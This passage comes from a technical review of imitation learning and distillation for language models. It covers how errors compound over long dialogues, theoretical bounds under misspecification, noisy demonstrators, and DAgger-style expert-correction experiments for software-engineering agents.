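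Repetition alone does not establish the cause either. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025) found that models tend to repeat the most frequent action in a history even when its reward is low. This could be self-delusion learned from text by knowledgeable people, or simple copying. *When Greedy Wins* (2025) trained models to play bandits, in part by imitating a standard strategy that uses only past rewards and so has no hidden knowledge. The trained models were still more likely than untrained ones to stop exploring too early.

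The closest comparison of demonstrators comes from Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*. In their task, an assistant recommends one of three flights in each of five rounds and has to infer the user's preferences from the user's choices. They fine-tuned models on dialogues by an oracle that knows the preferences and always recommends the right flight, or by a "Bayesian Assistant" that knows only the history and is often wrong. The less informed demonstrator was the better teacher:

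| Accuracy after five rounds (%) | No fine-tuning | Oracle | Bayesian Assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 37 | 61 | 76 |
| Llama 3 8B | 38 | 62 | 75 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 37 | 53 | 68 |

This fits Ortega and colleagues' argument but is not a clean test of it. The user reveals the right flight after every round, so the model has little reason to infer anything from its own recommendation. Users often reject the trained model's recommendations, which never happens in the oracle's dialogues. Nothing in the history explains the oracle's early choices, so they look random to a learner and are harder to learn from.

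*Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) estimates what the Gemma versions of these models believed about the user. It uses probes, which are simple predictors trained on a network's internal activity. The oracle-trained model's beliefs were less accurate, but they still contained more information than it used in its recommendations. Part of its weakness is therefore a failure to act on its beliefs.

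Related methods train a student model on its own partial solutions, with a teacher that can see the reference answer. Because the histories are the student's own, this resembles counterfactual teaching and should not cause self-delusion. But the student cannot see the answer, so it still cannot reproduce choices that depend on it. *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning* (2026) proves that, under the loss it studies, the student's best policy is the average of the teacher's policies over the references the teacher might have seen. In *DOPD* (2026), giving only the teacher extra information brought small early gains, then a decline. *DAPD* (2026) reduced the harm by comparing predictions made with matching information.

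The cause of that harm is also disputed. *Privileged Teachers Were Never About Teaching Knowledge* (2026) argues that seeing solutions makes the teacher reason less, and that the student learns to do the same. The review *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026) reports that the same information can harm models that reason at length and help ordinary instruction-tuned ones.

To test self-delusion directly, an experimenter could fine-tune two copies of a model on similar dialogues, one set written by demonstrators who knew a hidden fact and the other by demonstrators who did not. The experimenter would then insert the same randomly chosen action into both models' histories, as if each model had chosen it. If Ortega and colleagues are right, only the first model should become more confident of the fact.

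## How errors grow with the length of the interaction

A learner that copies its demonstrator well at each turn can still do badly over a long conversation, because one wrong response changes the history at every later turn. In the classical theory of imitation learning, the damage can grow with the square of the number of turns. Later work found that it need not grow at all if the learner can match its demonstrator, but a small model trained on a large model's dialogues often can't.

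### The quadratic bound

The classical result comes from Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*. It concerns a task of $T$ turns, each of which costs between 0 and 1. In a consultation, a useless or harmful response might cost 1 and any other response 0. Let $J(\pi)$ be the expected total cost of a policy. Let $\epsilon$ be the learner's error rate on the demonstrator's histories, which is the probability, averaged over the turns, that the learner responds differently from the demonstrator. Then

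$$
J(\pi_\theta) \le J(\pi_D) + T^2 \epsilon.
$$

The argument is simplest for a demonstrator that always gives the same response to the same history. Let $\epsilon_t$ be the error rate at turn $t$, so that the $\epsilon_t$ add up to $T\epsilon$. Until the learner first departs from the demonstrator, its history is one that the demonstrator would have produced. The probability that the first departure comes at turn $t$ is therefore at most $\epsilon_t$. After the departure, the history may be unlike anything in the record, so the argument assumes the worst, which is a cost of 1 at that turn and at every later one. The extra cost is then at most

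$$
\sum_{t=1}^{T} \epsilon_t\,(T - t + 1) \le T \sum_{t=1}^{T} \epsilon_t = T^2 \epsilon.
$$

One factor of $T$ comes from the number of turns in which the model can make a mistake, and the other from the number of turns that a mistake can spoil.

Suppose a learner has a 1% chance of making an error at each turn until its first error, and never recovers from that error. It is off track at turn $t$ with probability $1 - 0.99^t$, and adding these probabilities over all turns gives the expected number of turns off track. If instead the next turn always repairs an error, only the turns with errors are off track.

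| Turns in the dialogue | Off track, each error repaired by the next turn | Off track, no recovery | The bound $T^2\epsilon$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 50 | 0.5 | 10.9 | 25 |
| 100 | 1.0 | 37.2 | 100 |
| 200 | 2.0 | 114.3 | 400 |

If the model never recovers from an error, a 50-turn dialogue has about 20 times as many off-track turns as a 10-turn dialogue. The growth slows in longer dialogues because most of them have already gone wrong well before the end. At 200 turns, the bound is twice the length of the dialogue, so it is uninformative.

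The bound is even less informative for tasks that score only the final answer. *Projected Distillation* (2026) points out in its analysis of error growth that the loss on such a task cannot exceed 1, however many steps it takes. With 50 turns and a 1% error rate, the bound is 25, which is useless. In this toy case, 39.5% of the dialogues contain an error somewhere, so the learner could lose up to 39.5 percentage points of accuracy.

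### Recoverability

The two middle columns of the table differ only in recoverability, or how easily an interaction can get back on course after a mistake. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2011) measures this with a number $u$, the most that one wrong response can add to the total cost if the demonstrator takes over from the next turn. For a doctor who orders an unnecessary blood test, $u$ may be about 1, since the test wastes a turn and the consultation then continues normally. For a coding agent that deletes the only copy of a file, $u$ may be as large as the number of turns left.

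If the learner's error rate is $\epsilon$ on the histories that it produces itself, then

$$
J(\pi_\theta) \le J(\pi_D) + u T \epsilon.
$$

Ross and colleagues prove this by replacing the demonstrator with the learner one turn at a time. At first the demonstrator writes every response. Then the learner writes the first response and the demonstrator the rest, then the learner writes the first two, and so on until the learner writes them all. Each step changes who writes one response. The probability that the two disagree on that response is the learner's error rate at that turn, and a disagreement adds at most $u$ to the total loss. The $T$ steps together therefore add at most $uT\epsilon$ to the expected loss. With $u = 1$, a dialogue of 50 turns and a 1% error rate, this gives the 0.5 in the table. If a mistake can ruin five turns, it gives 2.5.

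A forgiving task is not enough to get this linear growth, because $\epsilon$ now refers to the learner's own histories, and behaviour cloning trains only on the demonstrator's. Ross and colleagues cite an example by Kääriäinen (2006) in which a learner trained with teacher forcing predicts a sequence one item at a time. In use, its input is its own previous output. With an error rate of $\epsilon$ in training, the expected number of wrong items in use is

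$$
\sum_{t=1}^{T} \frac{1 - (1 - 2\epsilon)^t}{2}.
$$

At a 1% error rate, this is 9.4 wrong items out of 50, and 28.7 out of 100. The formula holds if a wrong item makes the following items wrong too, until a second error happens to reverse the effect. A demonstrator who took over after the mistake would write the next item correctly, so $u$ is only 1. The learner stays off track because it was never trained on a sequence with a mistake in it.

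So the learner can recover from a mistake only if the task allows it and the learner knows how. A demonstrator who never makes the mistake never shows how to repair it, which is the main reason for asking a demonstrator to label the learner's own histories instead.

### A bound without the horizon

The classical bound takes the error rate per turn as given. Foster and colleagues asked a different question: how close does a learner get to its demonstrator after training on a given number of dialogues? They assume that the learner minimises the log loss, which is the ordinary cross-entropy loss summed over the responses, and that it chooses from a set of policies $\Pi$ that includes the demonstrator's. Under those conditions, training on $n$ independent trajectories gives, with a probability of at least $1 - \delta$,

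$$
D_H^2(P_\theta, P_D) \le \frac{2 \log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}.
$$

Here $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies in the set, and $D_H^2$ is the squared Hellinger distance between the two trajectory distributions:

$$
D_H^2(P, Q) = \sum_\tau \left( \sqrt{P(\tau)} - \sqrt{Q(\tau)} \right)^2.
$$

It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 2 when they have no trajectory in common. The bound has no term for the length of the dialogue.

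The proof is short, because minimising the log loss means maximising the probability of whole trajectories. Take a policy $\pi$ in the set whose trajectory distribution is at a distance $D$ from the demonstrator's. Training can select it only if it makes the $n$ recorded trajectories at least as probable as the demonstrator's own policy does. The probability of that is

$$
\Pr\left( \prod_{i=1}^{n} \frac{P_\pi(\tau_i)}{P_D(\tau_i)} \ge 1 \right) \le \left( \sum_\tau \sqrt{P_\pi(\tau)\,P_D(\tau)} \right)^n = \left( 1 - \frac{D^2}{2} \right)^n \le e^{-nD^2/2}.
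$$

The first step applies Markov's inequality to the square root of the product. At most $|\Pi|$ policies are at least that far away, so the probability that training selects any of them is at most $|\Pi|\,e^{-nD^2/2}$. Setting this equal to $\delta$ and solving for $D^2$ gives the bound. Each trajectory counts as a single draw from a distribution, however many turns it has.

For example, suppose the set contains a million policies, the record has 10,000 dialogues, and $\delta$ is 5%. Then $D_H^2$ is at most 0.0034 and $D_H$ at most 0.058. Rohatgi and colleagues' limit on the learner's shortfall in score also holds with $D_H$ in place of the total variation distance, so the shortfall is at most 5.8 percentage points for dialogues of any length. A real network has infinitely many possible settings, but the theorem extends to such cases by using another measure of how varied the policies are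 in place of the number of policies.

The bound can still grow with the horizon $T$ through $\log|\Pi|$ and the range of the score. If the learner had separate parameters for each turn, with $|\Pi_0|$ options at each, then $|\Pi|$ would be $|\Pi_0|^T$, and its logarithm would grow in proportion to $T$. Language models avoid this by using the same parameters at every turn, but longer tasks may still need a larger and more varied set of policies. The bound also requires the score for the whole dialogue to stay between 0 and 1. If each turn can add up to 1 to the loss, as in the classical set-up, the maximum loss is $T$ times as large.

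### Fixed error per turn or fixed number of dialogues

The toy case and the theorem are consistent because they hold different quantities fixed. In the toy case, the error rate stays at 1% per turn as the dialogues get longer, so the share of dialogues with at least one error rises from 39.5% at 50 turns to 63.4% at 100. The learner is therefore much worse at imitating whole trajectories when the dialogues are longer.

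The number of dialogues is fixed in the theorem. Suppose it is large enough to keep the probability of any error in a dialogue down to 5%. The error rate per turn is then about 0.10% in a 50-turn dialogue and about 0.05% in a 100-turn dialogue. If the learner never recovers from an error, on average about 1.3 of 50 turns are off track, or 2.5 of 100. The number of off-track turns doubles with the length, so the proportion stays at about 2.5%.

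The error rate per turn can fall in this way because longer dialogues contain more training data. A thousand dialogues of 100 turns contain 100,000 responses, twice as many as a thousand dialogues of 50 turns, and shared parameters let the learner apply what it learns from all of them at every turn. A developer who doubled the length but halved the number of dialogues would lose this advantage, because the number of responses would stay the same.

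How errors grow with the length of the interaction also depends on the choice of loss. The classical analysis measures how often the learner's response is wrong, or an upper bound on that. Rohatgi and colleagues note that log loss depends less on the horizon than other standard losses, such as squared error, even when the learner can match the demonstrator.

### Deterministic and stochastic demonstrators

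How quickly the shortfall in score shrinks with more data depends on whether the demonstrator is deterministic. Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, restate both of Foster and colleagues' results for total scores between 0 and $R$. Leaving out constant factors, they are:

| Demonstrator | Shortfall in score | To halve the bound |
|---|---|---|
| Always gives the same response to the same history | $R \log(\lvert\Pi\rvert/\delta)\,/\,n$ | Twice as many dialogues |
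| Chooses among responses at random | $R \sqrt{\log(\lvert\Pi\rvert/\delta)\,/\,n}$ | Four times as many dialogues |

Neither formula contains $T$, but the second shrinks more slowly as data is added. If a doctor has ordered the same test in 100 identical cases, the learner can infer that exceptions are rare, probably no more than a few per cent. If doctors choose between two tests by habit and each is equally likely, 100 cases typically give an estimate of how often each is chosen that is off by about five percentage points. Getting within half a point takes about 10,000 cases.

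Dialogue belongs in the second row because two people rarely phrase a reply identically, and a language model that serves as demonstrator normally samples its responses. But the second row describes the worst case for what the score depends on. Much of the randomness in dialogue is in the wording, and an error in how often the model uses each of two equally good phrasings does not lower the score.

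In the worst case, no method can improve on Foster and colleagues' rates. Sriraman and colleagues note that this includes methods that consult the demonstrator during training. In practice, such methods often do better than supervised fine-tuning, which suggests that real cases violate one of the theorem's conditions. The most obvious candidate is the condition that the learner can match its demonstrator.

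### When the learner cannot match the demonstrator

Rohatgi and colleagues study misspecification, where no policy in $\Pi$ reproduces the demonstrator. The natural standard is then the best policy in the set, and the question is how far the trained one falls behind it. They look for guarantees of the form

$$
D_H^2(P_\theta, P_D) \le C \cdot \min_{\pi \in \Pi} D_H^2(P_\pi, P_D) + \text{an error that shrinks as } n \text{ grows}.
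$$

The number $C$ is the approximation factor. With $C = 1$, a learner with enough data would be as good as the best policy available to it. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that for log loss, $C$ must grow at least in proportion to $T$, even with unlimited data and perfect optimisation.

*Square-Root Error Amplification in Proper Autoregressive Learning* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example of how this happens. In a version with 100 tokens, a large model writes each token by choosing between two options, A and B. It chooses at random with equal probability in 99% of conversations and always chooses A in the other 1%. The small model can tell the two kinds of conversation apart, but it has only one adjustable parameter, which ranges from 0 to 1 and affects its choices in both. It chooses A half the time in every conversation when the parameter is 0. Raising the parameter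 to 1 makes it choose A 73% of the time in the rare kind, which is closer to the large model's 100%, but also 52.5% of the time in the common kind, which is slightly above the large model's 50%.

| | Parameter at 0 | Parameter at 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on a common conversation | 69.31 | 69.44 |
| Loss on a rare conversation | 69.31 | 31.33 |
| Average loss | 69.31 | 69.06 |
| Largest possible shortfall in score, from 0 to 1 | 0.01 | about 0.2 |

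Training sets the parameter to 1 because that gives the lower average loss. At 0, however, the small model would copy the large one perfectly in 99% of conversations, so it would score at most one percentage point lower under any scoring rule. At 1, it could score about 20 points lower, because a slight bias towards A at each of 100 tokens adds up to a noticeable difference over the whole response.

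Minimizing the log loss leads to this bad tradeoff because a poorly predicted conversation adds to the loss at every token. A rare kind of conversation can therefore dominate training if it is long enough, but its frequency limits its effect on the score. In Jiang and colleagues' general version, the rare kind has probability $1/T$, and the parameter's effect on the common kind shrinks as $1/\sqrt{T}$. The trained model's squared Hellinger distance is then about 4 times the best model's at 100 tokens and about 310 times at 10,000.

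This mechanism differs from the one in the classical argument. The tokens in the example are independent of each other, so an early error does not lead the model into unfamiliar histories. The whole loss in quality comes from how training divides the model's limited capacity between kinds of conversation.

### A small model copying a large one

Distillation, in which a student model learns from a teacher model's outputs, is a plausible real case of misspecification, as Rohatgi and colleagues mention, because a student with fewer parameters may be unable to reproduce the teacher. Their guarantee bounds the student's shortfall in score by roughly $\sqrt{C}$ times the Hellinger distance between the best available student and the teacher. Suppose that distance is 0.02, so the best student is at most 2 points behind the teacher. If $C$ is about $T$, the trained student could be 20 points behind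 on trajectories of 100 steps, and at 2,500 steps the bound guarantees nothing. The relevant steps may be tokens, and a single long response would then reach that length.

These are worst cases, and neither paper measures how large $C$ is for language models. But the theory changes which remedies look promising. More dialogues from the same teacher reduce only the part of the error that shrinks with $n$. A larger student reduces the minimum distance, and a narrower dataset might too, if it leaves out kinds of conversation that the student cannot learn and will not need.

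If the teacher's token probabilities are available, Rohatgi and colleagues have another partial remedy. The log loss becomes infinite if the student gives a recorded token a probability of zero, and very large if the probability is tiny. They replace the student's probability in the loss with a mixture,

$$
-\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log\big( (1 - \lambda)\,\pi_\theta(y_t \mid h_t) + \lambda\,\pi_D(y_t \mid h_t) \big),
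$$

for a small $\lambda$. With $\lambda = 0.01$, a token to which the teacher gives a probability of 0.5 and the student zero adds 5.3 to the loss instead of infinity. This limits the influence of any single token, but the guarantee still has an approximation factor that grows about linearly with $T$.

### How much a better method could gain

A constant approximation factor is possible in principle. Rohatgi and colleagues achieve it by adapting the $\rho$-estimator, a statistical method that compares every policy with its strongest alternative on whole trajectories and limits the influence of any one trajectory. In the example with options A and B, this would prevent the rare conversations from outweighing the common ones. The method is impractical for large models because it requires minimising and maximising at once over products of many probability ratios.

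Rohatgi and colleagues also prove, more generally, that the approximation factor grows at least linearly with $T$ for any method that chooses the policy for each step in order, using only the demonstrator's behaviour up to that step and its own earlier choices. This result covers every loss that is a sum over steps, as long as each step has its own parameters. It also covers some methods that train on the learner's own histories, such as forward training, which fits a separate policy for each turn on the histories that the previously trained policies produce.

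The barrier is sometimes weaker than it sounds. The proof does not apply to language models, because they share parameters across steps. In the construction, the best policy's squared distance from the demonstrator is only $2^{-T}$. At 50 steps, even 50 times that value is less than one part in a trillion, so the resulting policy would be nearly perfect. The theorem rules out a better general guarantee for these methods, but it does not show that they fail badly. Rohatgi and colleagues leave open whether other ways of consulting the demonstrator can overcome the barrier. The example with A and B is stronger evidence against plain log loss, because it has shared parameters and a large error.

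Jiang and colleagues give an efficient algorithm for a simple class of models, which choose between two tokens using a weighted sum of fixed features. Its approximation factor is at most about $\sqrt{T}$, or 100 instead of 10,000 for a trajectory of 10,000 tokens, ignoring constants. They also prove that no efficient algorithm that returns a model of this class can do better in general, unless a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory is false.

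The algorithm reduces the weight of trajectories that have an unusually large effect on the parameters. Its objective penalizes discounting many ordinary trajectories more than discounting a few exceptional ones. The algorithm keeps a small amount of the usual unweighted training signal for stability. ReSURE, which reduces the weight of examples with an unusually high loss, is a cruder version of the same idea. The theory offers some justification for ReSURE even when the examples are good, because training on a demonstration that the student can't imitate can distort its other behaviour.

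### A dispute about the measure of distance

Xu, Yuan and Zhan (2026) argue in *Autoregressive Learning in Joint KL* that the growth in $C$ is an artefact of measuring error by the Hellinger distance. With the KL divergence between trajectory distributions, the approximation factor for log loss can be made arbitrarily close to 1 at any horizon. The length of the trajectory then affects only the part of the error that more data can remove, which grows in proportion to $T/n$. The result also assumes that the demonstrator's probability for a token is never more than a fixed multiple of the learner's.

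The result is correct and not very surprising. The average log loss is the KL divergence plus a constant, so training on it should find a policy with nearly the lowest divergence. But that policy's score may be far from the best. In the example with A and B, the KL divergence is 0.69 when the parameter is 0 and 0.44 when it is 1. Training therefore chooses 1, which raises the possible shortfall in score from 1 point to about 20.

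Xu and colleagues point out that a low KL divergence guarantees a good score, which helps when the best available policy has a divergence close to zero. In the example, no setting of the parameter gets the divergence below 0.31 at any conversation length, although the best-scoring policy steadily improves as $T$ grows. The Hellinger distance is more relevant to the model's behavior over a whole dialogue, and errors do amplify as the dialogue gets longer.

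### Noisy demonstrators

Misspecification cannot explain every case where training on the learner's own histories beats supervised fine-tuning. Sriraman and colleagues point to cases where the teacher and student have the same architecture, so the student should be able to match the teacher. They propose that the teacher is noisy and that the developer wants the student to match a clean version of it. In their model, the teacher gives the clean response with probability $1 - \eta$ at each step and an arbitrary one with probability $\eta$.

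Learning the clean policy from recorded trajectories can provably require a number of trajectories that grows exponentially with the horizon $T$, in proportion to $(1-\eta)^{-(T+2)}$, where $\eta$ is the probability of noise at each step. This is because a clean policy would reach the last step with a noise-free history, which only a fraction $(1-\eta)^{T-1}$ of the recorded trajectories have. With 5% noise, that fraction is 8% at 50 steps and 0.6% at 100. A learner that always gives its most probable response may avoid the noise at each step, but this leads it to histories that are rare in the recorded data.

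If the noisy demonstrator can respond to the learner's own histories, the required number of trajectories grows only as about the square of the horizon. The learner creates the clean histories itself, and the demonstrator responds to them correctly most of the time.

Sriraman and colleagues tested this on two tasks. In one, a model adds 31 numbers modulo 7 after learning from a demonstrator with no noise or 20% noise. In the other, it solves school mathematics problems from GSM-8K after learning from a teacher that samples at a temperature of 1 or 4 (a higher temperature makes unlikely tokens more frequent). Their method did about as well as supervised fine-tuning when there was little noise. With a lot of noise, it did much better than supervised fine-tuning and also beat the standard way of training on the learner's own histories.

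A temperature of 4 is far higher than anyone would use to generate training data, so the experiment shows that the effect exists but not how large it is in practice. The theory's main results also assume that the learner knows the amount and type of noise. The theory does not contradict Foster and colleagues' theorem, since supervised fine-tuning still matches the noisy demonstrator as well as before. The exponential growth comes from requiring the learner to do better than its data. This requirement matters most for long tasks, where a demonstrator with a 1% chance of a slip at each step completes 100 steps without a slip only 37% of the time.

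## Demonstrator labels on the learner's own histories

A learner trained only on its demonstrator's histories gets no practice at continuing from its own mistakes. The most direct remedy is to let the learner act and ask the demonstrator what it would have done at each point the learner reaches. Ross and colleagues developed this into an algorithm called DAgger ("dataset aggregation"). Swamy and colleagues found DAgger equivalent to counterfactual teaching, so it also prevents self-delusion. The demonstrator must be available during training, so studies of language models usually use a stronger model as the demonstrator.

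### The DAgger algorithm

DAgger alternates between collecting data and training:

1. Train the learner on the demonstrator's own dialogues, as in ordinary fine-tuning.
2. Let the learner act in the environment, and save every history it reaches.
3. Ask the demonstrator how it would respond to each of these histories.
4. Add the new pairs to the dataset, retrain on all of it, and return to step 2.

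After the last round, the developer keeps whichever trained policy does best on validation tasks. The loss is the same pair loss as in ordinary multi-turn fine-tuning, and the only change is that the learner helped to produce the histories.

Suppose a patient complains of a fever and the learner orders a liver test, where the doctor would have ordered a chest X-ray. The program saves the complaint as the history and the X-ray order as the target. The environment carries out the learner's order, so it returns the liver result. The program then asks the doctor again, now about a history that contains the fever and the result of a liver test the doctor would not have ordered.

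The demonstrator's order in the target now differs from the learner's order in the later history, so a single pass over the dialogue can no longer compute every loss. Each target needs its own training example or its own branch in a tree of shared histories.

The algorithm has one optional setting, a probability $\beta_i$ that the demonstrator acts in place of the learner at any step of round $i$. Ross and colleagues found that setting it to 1 in the first round and 0 afterwards often works best. Lowering it gradually can help when the early policies are very poor, because their runs may otherwise fill the dataset with the same few failures.

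After roughly $uT$ rounds, DAgger finds a policy whose performance gap to the demonstrator grows only linearly with the number of turns, $T$. Here $u$ is the most that one mistake can add to that gap if the demonstrator then takes over. This guarantee also assumes a strongly convex loss, which a large neural network does not have. The coding studies below use DAgger's idea, but they run at most five rounds on tasks that can last dozens of turns, so the guarantee does not apply to them.

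Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on two video games. In a racing game, they trained a simple steering program on a person's laps. More laps did not improve it, because the laps were nearly identical and did not teach it to recover from its mistakes. After 15 rounds of DAgger, with one lap per round, the kart no longer fell off the track. In Super Mario Bros., the demonstrator was a planning program that always jumped well before an obstacle. The learner often ended up right against one, with no training examples of how to get past it. DAgger's later rounds included those positions, and the learner got unstuck.

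In a third test, a program read handwritten words letter by letter, using its previous guess as an input. It reached 83.6% accuracy with teacher forcing and 85.5% with DAgger. The gain is small, probably because only one input depended on the learner's own output. DAgger could help a language model more, because the model's earlier responses can make up much of its input.

### Handing over in the middle of a run

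Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-Policy Expert Corrections*, adapted DAgger to agents that fix software bugs. "On-policy" means that the learner itself produced the data. Each of their runs is on-policy up to a random turn, when the demonstrator takes over:

1. The program draws a turn number from 0 to 30.
2. The learner works on the bug until that turn.
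3. The program rewrites the history in the demonstrator's prompt and tool-call format, and the demonstrator finishes the run. Nothing tells it that another model wrote the earlier turns.
4. The program keeps the run only if the final code passes the task's unit tests.
5. The learner trains on the demonstrator's turns, with a loss mask of 0 on its own.

If the learner submits its solution before the hand-over, the program discards the run, since it contains nothing to train on.

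This design has two advantages over DAgger. Unit tests can check the outcome of a finished run, but not a single DAgger label. The demonstrator's turns also stay in the history, so one pass can compute the loss on all of them. However, the learner gets no labels for the turns before the hand-over, so it gets examples of how to rescue a run that it began badly, but not of what it should have done at the turns where it went wrong.

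The larger learner in the study was a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder model that had already trained on 2,000 runs by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was also the demonstrator. Lauffer and colleagues tested this learner on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues.

| Further training data for the 32B learner | Issues resolved (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 31.2 |
| 3,000 demonstrator runs | 36.0 |
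| 961 demonstrator runs and 961 hand-over runs | 39.0 |
| 2,000 demonstrator runs and 961 hand-over runs | 40.0 |

The second and fourth rows give the fairest comparison because they have almost the same number of runs. When hand-over runs replaced a third of the demonstrator's runs, the trained model resolved 20 more issues out of 500. Early experiments suggested that the mixture also works better than either kind of data alone.

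Comparisons with other groups' models are less clear. SWE-smith-LM-32B, which was trained only on demonstrator runs, scored 36.4% in Lauffer and colleagues' evaluation, but its developers had reported 40.2%. Lauffer and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model resolved 20.8%, against 15.2% for the corresponding SWE-smith model, but it was trained on 8,943 runs and the SWE-smith model on 5,016.

Lauffer and colleagues also varied when the hand-over happened, with 372 hand-over runs and 372 demonstrator runs in each condition. The resolution rate was 31.0% for hand-overs at turns 0 to 6, 32.4% for turns 7 to 15, and 32.6% for turns 16 to 30. They conclude that later hand-overs help more, but the difference between the earliest and latest conditions is only eight issues.

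### Measuring covariate shift by turn

The case for these methods depends on covariate shift, the difference between the training histories and those the learner encounters when it acts. Lauffer and colleagues measured this shift on 10 tasks, with 50 runs from each model. The learners were the two SWE-smith models, both already fine-tuned on runs by the demonstrator, Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

An embedding model turned the history at each turn into a vector of 4,096 numbers, which places similar texts close together. For each turn, the researchers took groups of ten vectors and fitted a Gaussian distribution to each group. They then computed the Fréchet distance between the learner's groups and the demonstrator's. For means $\mu_1, \mu_2$ and covariance matrices $\Sigma_1, \Sigma_2$, its square is

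$$
d^2 = \lVert \mu_1 - \mu_2 \rVert^2 + \operatorname{Tr}\!\left( \Sigma_1 + \Sigma_2 - 2\,(\Sigma_1 \Sigma_2)^{1/2} \right).
$$

The first term measures how far apart the typical histories are, and the second how differently they vary.

The distance between the learners' histories and the demonstrator's dipped slightly until about turn 10, rose sharply until turn 30, and then kept rising more slowly. The distance between two samples of the demonstrator's runs stayed very low throughout. The learners' histories therefore moved away from the demonstrator's, even though the learners had been fine-tuned on its runs.

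The curve does not show how much harm the drift does. Each history contains all the earlier ones, so a harmless early difference, such as reading files in another order, affects every later measurement. Ten vectors are also very few for estimating a distribution in 4,096 dimensions. A more informative experiment would compare the curve before and after training on hand-over runs.

### When the learner's own turns become targets

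Two of the data-cleaning steps, masking the loss on the learner's turns and filtering out repetitive runs, mattered about as much as the hand-over itself. The filter removed a run if the agent took exactly the same action three times in a row or used a file-reading command at least 20 times in a row.

| Issues resolved (%) | 7B learner, SWE-bench Lite | 32B learner, SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
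| Before training on hand-over runs | 13.3 | 31.2 |
| Full method | 17.0 | 40.0 |
| Without the mask on the learner's turns | 17.0 | 31.8 |
| Without the repetition filter | 11.0 | 36.4 |

For the 32B model, removing the mask eliminated almost all of the gain. Without the mask, the learner trained on its own mistaken turns as well as the demonstrator's turns. Its failures then resembled those of the original model. A judge model attributed 47% of its failed submissions to not following instructions, compared with 41% before training and 24% with the full method. The 7B model performed no worse without the mask, and the study does not establish why the two sizes differ.

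The repetition filter removed 45 runs at 32B, or 3.6%, all of which had passed the unit tests. Leaving them in lowered the score by 3.6 points. Some bugs are easy enough that an agent can fix them even after repeating the same actions many times, and a long loop puts dozens of nearly identical targets into the loss. In the published example of a hand-over run, the learner reads pieces of the same three files more than 20 times in a row before the demonstrator takes over, so the filter seems to have missed a run that its own rule should have removed.

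Lauffer and colleagues also fine-tuned learners only on their own successful runs. These runs had no covariate shift and had passed both the unit tests and the repetition filter. The 7B model gained little or nothing, and the 32B model became much worse. The benefit of hand-over runs therefore can't be explained by the learner's histories alone. The learner also needs to copy responses better than its own. Passing the tests shows only that the final code works, so fine-tuning on a successful run also trains the model to imitate any poor turns in it.

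### Mixing learner and demonstrator turn by turn

Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, stayed closer to the original algorithm. At every turn, the demonstrator writes a response, which becomes the training target. The program executes that response with probability $\beta$ and otherwise executes the learner's response. The learner therefore gets a training target even at turns where it makes a mistake.

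Training had five rounds, each with a new batch of 512 tasks. The probability $\beta$ that the demonstrator wrote a given turn started at 1 and fell by 0.2 per round until it reached 0.6. The learner wrote none of the turns in the first round, 20% in the second and 40% in the others. At 40%, the learner has about a 1% chance of writing five particular turns in a row. Most histories were largely the demonstrator's work, and training never reached the fully on-policy stage that DAgger aims for.

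A second version resembled the hand-over method, except that the demonstrator also labelled the learner's turns. The learner wrote the first part of each run, up to 40 turns, and the demonstrator wrote the rest. Both versions kept any run that ended in a valid submission, even if the code failed the tests.

Li, Qiang and colleagues used Qwen3 models of 4 and 8 billion parameters as learners and a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 coding model as the demonstrator. They compared their methods with three others: plain fine-tuning on the demonstrator's successful runs; GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that reinforces the better of several runs at the same task; and on-policy distillation, in which the demonstrator scores the learner's own responses.

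| Tasks resolved (%) | 4B, held-out SWE-Gym | 4B, SWE-bench Verified | 8B, held-out SWE-Gym | 8B, SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5.0 | 11.2 | 2.0 | 7.7 |
| GRPO | 8.0 | 11.6 | 4.0 | 8.2 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 15.0 | 22.9 | 12.0 | 23.4 |
| On-policy distillation | 16.0 | 23.4 | 16.0 | 26.2 |
| Learner starts, demonstrator finishes | 16.0 | 24.5 | 17.0 | 27.3 |
| Turn-by-turn mixing | 17.0 | 27.3 | 19.0 | 29.8 |

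Turn-by-turn mixing had the highest score in every column. On SWE-bench Verified, it beat plain fine-tuning by 4.4 points at 4B and 6.4 at 8B. The evaluation left out 34 of the 500 issues because their software would not build, so 4.4 points is about 20 issues. The held-out SWE-Gym set has only 100 tasks, so gaps of one or two points there mean little.

The low GRPO scores are weak evidence about reinforcement learning in general. GRPO trained on 293 tasks of moderate difficulty, while the other methods used 2,338, and it had no help from a stronger model. Its initial 4B model submitted a solution in only 52% of tasks, which is a poor starting point for a method that learns from success.

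Most of the gain from plain fine-tuning came from teaching the 4B model to submit solutions. Its submission rate rose from 52% to 98%, but the share of submissions that were correct rose only from about 21% to 23%. The untrained model may have submitted mainly on easier tasks, which would hide some of the improvement from fine-tuning. Turn-by-turn mixing gave almost the same submission rate but also improved the solutions, with 28% of submissions correct.

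### A divergence that returns

Li, Qiang and colleagues measured covariate shift through its effect on the learner's choices. They let the 4B learner attempt 100 tasks and compared its next-token probabilities with the demonstrator's at every position it reached. The measure was the reverse KL divergence, which for one position is

$$
D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_D) = \sum_{v} \pi_\theta(v) \log \frac{\pi_\theta(v)}{\pi_D(v)},
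$$

with the sum over all tokens $v$ in the vocabulary. It is high when the learner favours tokens that the demonstrator considers unlikely. This is more informative than a distance between texts, because a harmless difference in the history does not raise it if the two models would continue in the same way.

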